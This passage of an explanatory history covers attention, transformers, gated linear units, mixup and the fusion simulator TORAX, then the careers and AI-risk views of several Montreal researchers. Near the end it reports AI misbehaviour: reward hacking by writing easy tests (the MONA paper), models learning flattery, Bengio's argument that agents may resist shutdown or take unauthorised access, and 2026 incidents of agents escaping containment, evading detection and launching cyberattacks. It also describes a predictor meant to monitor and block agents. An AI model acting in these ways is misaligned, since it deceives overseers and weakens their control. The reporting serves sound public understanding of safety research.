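| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, longer training | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The attention model trained on shorter sentences beat the model without attention trained on longer ones. Without attention, quality fell sharply as sentences grew, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long sentence about hospital doctors, the model without attention translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that meant "based on his state of health", while the attention model translated the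 phrase correctly.

The comparison does not isolate attention perfectly, because the attention model's encoder also read the sentence in both directions and so had more units. But the pattern across sentence lengths is what one would expect if the fixed summary was the main obstacle. Moses, helped by another 418 million words of single-language text, still scored higher on the full test set, as did Google's system without attention. The case for attention in 2014 therefore rested on how much it improved a given network.

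### What the transformer kept and added

The 2014 system added attention to recurrent networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built the transformer by removing the recurrence, as described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They kept the encoder and decoder, autoregressive output, and the method of computing attention with scores, a softmax and a weighted sum. The transformer uses attention in three ways, one of which lets the decoder draw on the source sentence much as Bahdanau's did.

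The main addition was to rely throughout on self-attention, in which each word draws on the other words in its sentence. Earlier researchers had used self-attention, but mostly alongside recurrent networks. A recurrent network must process a 50-word sentence in 50 successive steps. Self-attention handles all positions at once during training and connects any two words directly, however far apart they are.

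The team also replaced the small scoring network with a simpler operation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Each word has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The score for a pair of words is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Graphics chips compute dot products very fast. With lists of length d_k = 64, dot products typically have a spread of about 8, which would push nearly all the weight onto one word and leave almost no gradient. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 corrects this.

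The original transformer ran eight such calculations, or "heads", in parallel in each attention layer, so that each could pick up different relationships. Since attention by itself ignores word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a signal for each word's position. The large version scored 41.8 BLEU on the 2014 English-French test after 3.5 days of training on eight chips, although it trained on about three times as many sentence pairs as Bahdanau's model.

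The transformer also shares a drawback that Bahdanau and colleagues had pointed out. Attention needs a score for every pair of words, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. That mattered little for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but a language model may have to handle whole books. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a language model for personal devices, therefore restricts three of every four attention layers to a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

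### Dauphin's gated linear unit

Dauphin also wanted to get rid of recurrence. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016), published six months before the transformer, used a convolutional network to predict each word. Such a network applies the same weights to every short window of neighbouring words, and stacking layers widens the stretch of text it covers. By then, Dauphin had graduated from the Montreal lab and was working at Facebook AI Research.

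Each layer uses a gated linear unit:

h(X) = (X ∗ W + b) ⊙ sigm(X ∗ V + c)

X holds the input and ∗ means convolution. The first bracket computes a value, and the second computes a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. If the value is 3 and the number inside the gate is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 2.64. If the number inside is −2 instead, the gate is 0.12 and the output is 0.36. The network learns which features to pass on, depending on the input.

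An older gate, borrowed from the LSTM, applied tanh to the value before gating it. When the input to tanh is 2, its slope is only 0.07, so the gradient on that path shrinks to a fourteenth or less at each such layer. The gated linear unit leaves out the tanh, so an open gate lets the gradient through almost unchanged.

Dauphin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that come next. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to choosing among 40 equally likely words. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, their network scored 44.9, against 48.7 for an LSTM, and a larger version of their network scored 37.2. On a set of almost a billion words, their largest network scored 31.9 after two weeks on eight graphics chips. The best comparable LSTM did slightly better, at 30.6, but took three weeks on 32 chips. Their network could also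 process a single text about 20 times as fast as an LSTM of similar quality.

They found that context beyond about 40 words helped little, and concluded that language modelling did not strictly need the unlimited context of recurrent networks. That conclusion has held up less well than their gate. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a language model for mathematics and search, accepts about 256,000 tokens of context.

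### SwiGLU

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and then a small feed-forward network processes each word separately. The original feed-forward network multiplies its input by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put gated units there instead. Noam Shazeer had also helped to design the transformer. His most widely used variant is SwiGLU:

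FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

Swish(x) is x × sigm(x), a smooth relative of ReLU. SwiGLU has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. The ReLU version had a log perplexity of 1.677, compared with 1.663 for Dauphin's original gate and 1.636 for SwiGLU (lower is better).

Swish without a gate scored 1.683, slightly worse than ReLU, so the gain comes from the gating. A later comparison, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), supports this. The standard transformer and one with plain Swish both had a loss of 1.865, while Dauphin's gate lowered it to 1.834 and a close variant of SwiGLU lowered it to 1.807.

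It is less clear why gating helps. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. An argument about gradients motivated Dauphin's version, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Removing the sigmoid from the gate raised perplexity by about 20 points in Dauphin's experiments but improved results in Shazeer's.

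SwiGLU needs more computation and memory during training than simpler functions, according to *MoEBlaze* (2026). It also multiplies two values computed from the same input, so its output can become very large even when training keeps the weights small. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports this problem and favours capping the values inside the layer.

Most high-performance language models nevertheless use gated linear units, usually SwiGLU, as *ExpertWeaver* (2026) notes. *Muse Glimmer 30B* has SwiGLU in all 52 of its layers, and *ZGCM-1* uses it too. Both reports credit Shazeer, who introduced the SwiGLU formula, but the gated linear unit it builds on was Dauphin's.

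### Saddle points and mixup

Two other papers by Dauphin concern how networks learn. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that saddle points are a bigger obstacle to gradient descent than poor local minima, where many researchers feared it would get stuck. At a local minimum, every small change to the weights makes the error worse. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but the error rises in some directions and falls in others.

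The intuition is that if the error were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently, it would curve up in all of 10 directions about once in 1,000 cases, and in all of 100 directions practically never. Real networks have far more directions, one for each weight. Results from physics on random functions suggest that points with a high error and zero gradient are almost always saddles, and that most local minima have an error close to the lowest possible. The group found the same broad pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images.

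The error 5x² − y² has a saddle at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 0.1), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to (0, 0.12), so y changes in the right direction but only slightly. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. Because the curvature along y is negative, this reverses the step in y, and the method lands exactly on the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the curvature instead, which moves to (0, 0.2) and escapes the saddle faster. On a deep autoencoder, ordinary gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0. Switching to their method lowered the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69.

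Computing all the curvatures is impossible for a large network, so that experiment used an approximation in 500 directions. Dauphin went back to a form of gradient descent for the gated convolutional network of 2016. Credit for the saddle-point work is also shared. Dauphin was first author, with Cho and Bengio among the co-authors, but *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014) had presented the argument and the method a month earlier. Razvan Pascanu was first author of that paper, with Ganguli and Dauphin among the co-authors.

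Mixup, a method for training classifiers, is simpler. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blended random pairs of training examples along with their labels:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

If λ is 0.7, mixup blends a picture of a cat and one of a dog into a single image, in which each pixel is 70% of the cat's value plus 30% of the dog's, with the label "70% cat, 30% dog". It picks a new random λ for each batch of examples, so the blends vary. Training on these blends encourages the network to change its answer gradually between examples and makes memorisation harder. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, mixup cut one network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2%. When the researchers replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the final error rate was 30.9% with mixup and 73.9% without.

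Mixup's benefits against adversarial examples were narrower. It cut the error rate under Goodfellow's one-step attack from 90.7% to 75.2%, but an attacker with full access to the network who took ten smaller steps still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Hongyi Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the first author. The three Facebook researchers, Moustapha Cisse, Dauphin and David Lopez-Paz, are listed alphabetically, so the author list doesn't show how much Dauphin contributed.

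*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves with a small example that mixup also changes what a model learns. One input is labelled positive a quarter of the time, and another is labelled positive three quarters of the time. A simple model learns exactly those probabilities with ordinary training, but mixup pulls both predictions towards one half.

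## Where they went, what they lead and what they say about AI risk

By the end of 2017, Goodfellow, Larochelle, Dauphin and Cho were all working for Google or Facebook, at least part-time. Three of them have since had more varied careers.

| Person | Dates | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow | 2014–2016 | Google Brain |
| | 2016–2017 | OpenAI |
| | 2017–2019 | Google again |
| | 2019–2022 | Apple, director of machine learning in the Special Projects Group |
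| | 2022–2025 (end date unconfirmed) | DeepMind |
| Cho | since 2015 | New York University |
| | 2017–2020 | Facebook AI Research |
| | about 2021–2026 | Prescient Design, then Genentech |
| | since 2026 | Ortet, chief executive |
| Larochelle | until 2015 | Whetlab, co-founder |
| | 2015–2016 | Twitter |
| | 2016–2025 | Google's Montreal lab |
| | since September 2025 | Mila, scientific director |

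### Goodfellow: security, Apple and fusion

At Google Brain, Goodfellow continued his work on adversarial examples by leading a "red team" that studied how attackers can fool machine learning systems. He also worked with Nicolas Papernot, Martín Abadi and others on differentially private training. This method limits how much any one training example can affect the model, usually by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. Inspecting the model then reveals very little about whether a particular person's record was in the data.

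Goodfellow's project at Apple was confidential, and he told Mila that the secrecy made the team more collaborative because everyone wanted the same project to succeed. He resigned in April 2022 in protest at Apple's plan to bring employees back to the office, and joined DeepMind that summer. He had worried about climate change for years, and chose DeepMind because of its paper on controlling fusion reactors with reinforcement learning.

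A fusion reactor is too expensive and fragile for a reinforcement learning system to train on by trial and error, so Goodfellow worked on the simulator. He says most of this work was writing code to solve differential equations, not machine learning. The first public result was TORAX, released as open-source software (Citrin, Goodfellow et al., 2024). Jonathan Citrin was the first of the paper's fourteen authors and Goodfellow the second.

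TORAX simulates a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines very hot gas, or plasma, with magnetic fields. The magnetic field forms closed surfaces, nested like the layers of an onion. Heat spreads so quickly along each surface that the simulator can treat the surface's temperature as uniform. It therefore only has to calculate how heat and particles move between surfaces, which reduces the problem from three dimensions to one, along a line from the centre of the plasma to its edge. Along this line, TORAX tracks the ion temperature, the electron temperature, the electron density and the magnetic flux, which determines the electric current.

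The program divides the line into cells and keeps a balance for each one. Leaving out corrections for the plasma's shape, the rule is:

rate of change = (flow in − flow out) / cell width + source

With 25 cells, each is 0.04 wide. If the flow into a cell is 0.50, the flow out is 0.46 and a heater supplies 2, the quantity rises at a rate of (0.50 − 0.46) / 0.04 + 2 = 3.

The simulator must then move forward in time, and large steps can give absurd results. Suppose a temperature starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to its current value. A simple method uses the rate at the start of the step, so a step of length 3 gives 1 − 3 × 1 = −2, which is impossible. An implicit method uses the rate at the end of the step, so it solves x = 1 − 3x and gets 0.25. This is physically possible but inaccurate, since the true value is about 0.05. TORAX lets users choose either method or a mixture.

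Implicit steps are harder in a real plasma, where the flow of heat depends on the temperatures the program is solving for. One of TORAX's solvers handles this by guessing the next state, measuring how badly the guess violates the equations, and correcting it. The correction depends on how each error changes with each unknown. A simulation of three quantities in 25 cells has 75 unknowns, so it has 75 × 75 = 5,625 of these rates of change. If a correction would make a temperature negative, the solver shortens it and tries again.

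The developers of RAPTOR, an older simulator, had to work out the formulas for these slopes by hand. TORAX gets them automatically from JAX, a Google programming library that does the job Theano did in Montreal. Detailed simulations with older programs can take hours or days, and automatic slopes make it easier to plug in neural networks that imitate the slow physics calculations. Researchers can also use the slopes to improve the plan for a plasma pulse by gradient descent, adjusting settings such as the heating power instead of a network's weights.

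Citrin and colleagues checked TORAX against RAPTOR and found that the simulated plasmas agreed. This is good evidence that TORAX solves its equations correctly, but not that those equations describe a given reactor. Two years later, *TokaGrad* (2026), which presents a newer differentiable simulator, used TORAX as the established program for comparison. The comparison covered only a simple operating mode, because TORAX lacked the newer program's treatment of the transition to a state in which the plasma holds its heat better.

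Goodfellow also worked on the factual accuracy of language models at DeepMind, and he contributed to a safety paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). *MONA* studies reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. If a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded when the tests pass, ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write easy tests. Under MONA, each step is rewarded only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks, so the model gains nothing in training from making the second step easier. Goodfellow and David Elson built the pilot version of the test-writing task, and Goodfellow helped with the first experiments. The paper appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Goodfellow,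 Ian*, has nothing between 2020 and that paper, a gap that includes most of his time at Apple.

Goodfellow's current job is uncertain. He was still at DeepMind when Mila interviewed him in spring 2025. The online encyclopedia entry *Ian Goodfellow* reports that he left Google that year and, citing his LinkedIn profile, that he was co-founding a startup as of July 2026. The entry does not name the company, so this still needs to be confirmed.

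### Cho: from translation to medicine

Cho joined New York University in 2015 and received tenure in 2019. He worked at Facebook AI Research from 2017 to 2020, then co-founded Prescient Design, which used machine learning to design antibodies and other drugs. The biotechnology company Genentech bought Prescient Design, and Cho later set up Genentech's frontier research team.

The approach there was "lab in the loop", in which a model proposes molecules, a laboratory makes and tests some of them, and the results go back into the training data before the next round. The method suits drug design because there is far less data on molecules than on text, so it helps to choose each experiment carefully.

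In September 2026 Cho became chief executive of a new company, Ortet (2026), which launched with $500 million committed by the health technology company Thoreau. Ortet plans to train one large model on biological, clinical, operational and financial information, organised around the individual patient, so that knowledge from one area should improve predictions in another. For example, whether a treatment helps a patient depends on biology, but also on whether the patient can get an appointment and whether an insurer will pay. Cho remains a professor at New York University, where he has held a chair in health statistics since 2025.

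The company has yet to show that this works. Yicai's *一家连demo都没有的医疗大模型公司，凭什么拿到5亿美金？* ("How did a medical AI company without even a demo get $500 million?", 2026) reported that Thoreau will pay out the money in stages as the work progresses. It also reported that Ortet is building its model from scratch, whereas most medical AI companies adapt a general language model. Chen Gang, the founder of a kidney-care AI company, told Yicai that training from scratch made little sense because general models improve so fast that they will absorb specialised skills. Zhang Chao, who founded another medical AI company, thought it was worthwhile if a company had enough good private data, its task differed clearly from ordinary language tasks, and the gains covered the cost. He thought Ortet might meet two or all three of these conditions.

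Yicai offered Delphi-2M as a counterexample. This small model predicts people's future diseases from their medical history and habits, and Yicai described it as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-2. That cannot be right, since Delphi-2M has about 2.2 million weights and even the smallest GPT-2 has more than 100 million. Delphi-2M uses GPT-2's design but was trained from scratch on health records, so it modestly supports Ortet's approach, though its task is much narrower than Ortet's.

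Data will probably matter more than the starting point. Thoreau's other partners include Ensemble, which manages billing for hospitals, and Penelope Health, which tracks health policy and insurance rules. Yicai inferred from this that Ortet already has access to all four kinds of data. In its launch statement, Ortet describes the two companies only as Thoreau's partners and does not announce any agreement to share patient records.

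### Larochelle: from Google back to Montreal

Larochelle co-founded the startup Whetlab with colleagues from Toronto. Its software automated the tedious work of choosing settings, such as the learning rate, before training a machine learning model. Each trial can take hours, so the software built a statistical model of past trials and used it to pick the next settings to try. Twitter bought Whetlab in 2015, and Larochelle worked briefly in Twitter's machine learning division.

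In November 2016, Hugo Larochelle opened Google Brain's Montreal office. He led it until 2025, staying on after Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. His teams worked on new learning techniques, the navigation of internet balloons and the analysis of birdsong. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t*, Larochelle left partly because Google had become less willing to publish its research and work with universities.

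Larochelle was already interested in open research in 2022, when he, Cho and Raia Hadsell of DeepMind founded *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Large machine learning conferences have fixed deadlines, and their reviewers often reject papers because the results seem unimportant. TMLR accepts submissions all year. Its reviewers assess whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, but they don't have to predict the work's influence.

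Larochelle succeeded Laurent Charlin, who had filled in as Mila's scientific director since Bengio became an adviser in May 2025. The scientific director chairs the Scientific Council, decides who may be affiliated with the institute and helps raise money. Larochelle told BetaKit, in *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, that his priorities are to keep up the quality of research, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new startups.

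He is also encouraging more of what he calls "AI and x", where x is another field, such as ecology or medicine. His example is a project with the doctoral student Mélisande Teng and the ecologist Etienne Laliberté. They train vision models to count and identify the trees in a forest from drone footage. Companies pay to plant forests that absorb carbon, and fraud is a concern in that market, so an independent count would help buyers. Laliberté has started a company, Rubisco AI, to sell the technology.

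Larochelle wants universities to pursue basic problems that industry neglects, such as training models with much less energy and building systems that keep learning after training. Hemmadi interviewed him about two months after he took office, so the interview is better evidence of his plans than of any change at Mila.

### Other alumni

Dauphin moved from Facebook to Google. Bahdanau became a research scientist at ServiceNow, a business software company, and an adjunct professor at McGill. Pascanu joined DeepMind in 2014, and David Warde-Farley, who co-wrote the GAN paper, joined later.

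William Fedus, from a later generation of students, did his doctorate under both Bengio and Larochelle. At Google he helped develop the Switch Transformer, a language model that sends each word to only one of many sub-networks, so it can have far more weights without much more computation per word. At OpenAI he then led post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He left in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs, which aims to have AI systems plan physical experiments and learn from them.

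### Bengio's warnings and LawZero

Bengio has become one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that the change came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He felt "desperate" because he could see that people might lose control of very powerful systems, and he had no idea how to prevent it. In 2023 he and Hinton signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

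He set out the reasoning most clearly in a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Companies first train a language model to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. After training ends, the model acts as if it were still seeking rewards. Training rewards human approval, among other things, and people often prefer flattery to the truth, so models learn to flatter.

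Bengio's argument for more serious misbehaviour adds that almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it stays switched on and has more control over its surroundings. A system that is good at finding ways to reach goals may therefore resist shutdown or acquire access nobody gave it, even though no one trained it to do either. Bengio expects more capable systems to be better at finding such strategies. He was writing after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks. The incidents fit his account, which he presents as a set of hypotheses, but they don't show that a future system could overpower humanity.

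Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to try to address AI risk. Its funders include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its researchers are working on what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals of its own and not try to please its users.

One use would be to supervise AI agents. If an agent proposed deleting files to free up space, the predictor might estimate a 20% chance that they were the only copy of something important. A simple rule could then block any action with a risk above 1%. The predictor gains nothing from a high or low estimate, so in theory it has no incentive to mislead.

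Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that this work had raised his optimism "by a big margin". That is compatible with the warning he published eight months later, since he is more confident that a safe design exists but companies are still building the goal-seeking agents that worry him. Goldman added that few others who focus on catastrophic risk share Bengio's confidence. The approach depends on whether a system can become extremely good at prediction without developing goals, and on whether companies under commercial pressure would use it. Bengio also thinks the technical work is not enough. He appointed a board, chaired by Maria Eitel and including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, partly to keep the technology from becoming a "tool of domination".

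### Cho's objection

Cho publicly disagreed with Bengio, his former supervisor, in 2023. He complained to VentureBeat that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". His main example was a US Senate hearing on AI. He said that when a senator raised the military use of AI, which was already happening, OpenAI's Sam Altman offered no proposal for regulating it. He also said that nobody discussed how AI could make health care fairer and more efficient.

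Cho also objected to the authority that the press and the public gave to a few famous researchers. Thousands of people had built machine learning over decades, he argued, so putting Hinton's and Bengio's names at the top of open letters misrepresented the field. In his view, forecasts about AI depend on subjective judgements of how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, and eminent scientists have no special insight into either. He does not usually say how large he thinks the risk is, because people might give his opinion too much weight.

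In the interview, Cho agreed that a rogue AI could "of course" be dangerous, so it doesn't show that he thinks the danger is small. He dismissed both the prediction that AI will kill everyone and the prediction that it will cure everything. His claim is about attention, and a single hearing is weak evidence for it. His point about authority is stronger, since a Turing Award doesn't make a forecast accurate, but it doesn't answer Bengio's argument about rewards and goals. Neither does his criticism of effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on extinction risk. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the group that published the 2023 statement, has since changed its name and now backs LawZero. Readers may reasonably want to know about this funding, but it doesn't make Bengio's argument wrong.

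Bengio has answered the general objection, though not Cho by name. In a 2024 blog essay, he argued that society should deal with present and future harms together, and that people worried about either have a common interest in public oversight of AI companies. The 2026 incidents, which happened three years after Cho spoke, have also made present and future harms harder to separate. An AI agent that breaks out of its containment is a present harm, and it is the kind of behaviour that Bengio had warned about.

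### Goodfellow, Larochelle and Krueger

Goodfellow has worried about AI since he was a teenager, when cyberpunk fiction and the computer game *Deus Ex* made him think about surveillance and totalitarian government. He told Mila in 2025 that the biggest challenge is that AI has become "a field with consequences". Powerful people and institutions want to steer it, for good or ill, and he finds it hard to know how a scientist should act responsibly among them. He advised students to consider how their work could be beneficial, and pointed out that law and public policy need people who understand AI. In that interview he worried mainly about what people do with AI, and he did not say how likely he thought extinction was.

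Larochelle told BetaKit that he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but believed the technology was ready for businesses to adopt widely. He wants Mila to promote AI literacy and responsible use. His emphasis differs from Bengio's, and the two now lead organisations with different purposes, but Larochelle did not take a position on extinction in either remark.

David Krueger, who did his doctorate at Mila and later returned to the Université de Montréal as a professor, is closer to Bengio and also signed the 2023 statement. In 2025 he and several co-authors described a slower route to disaster, which they called "gradual disempowerment". Governments depend on people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and people could lose their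 influence. A goal-free predictor of the kind LawZero is developing would not prevent this by itself, because the problem could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.
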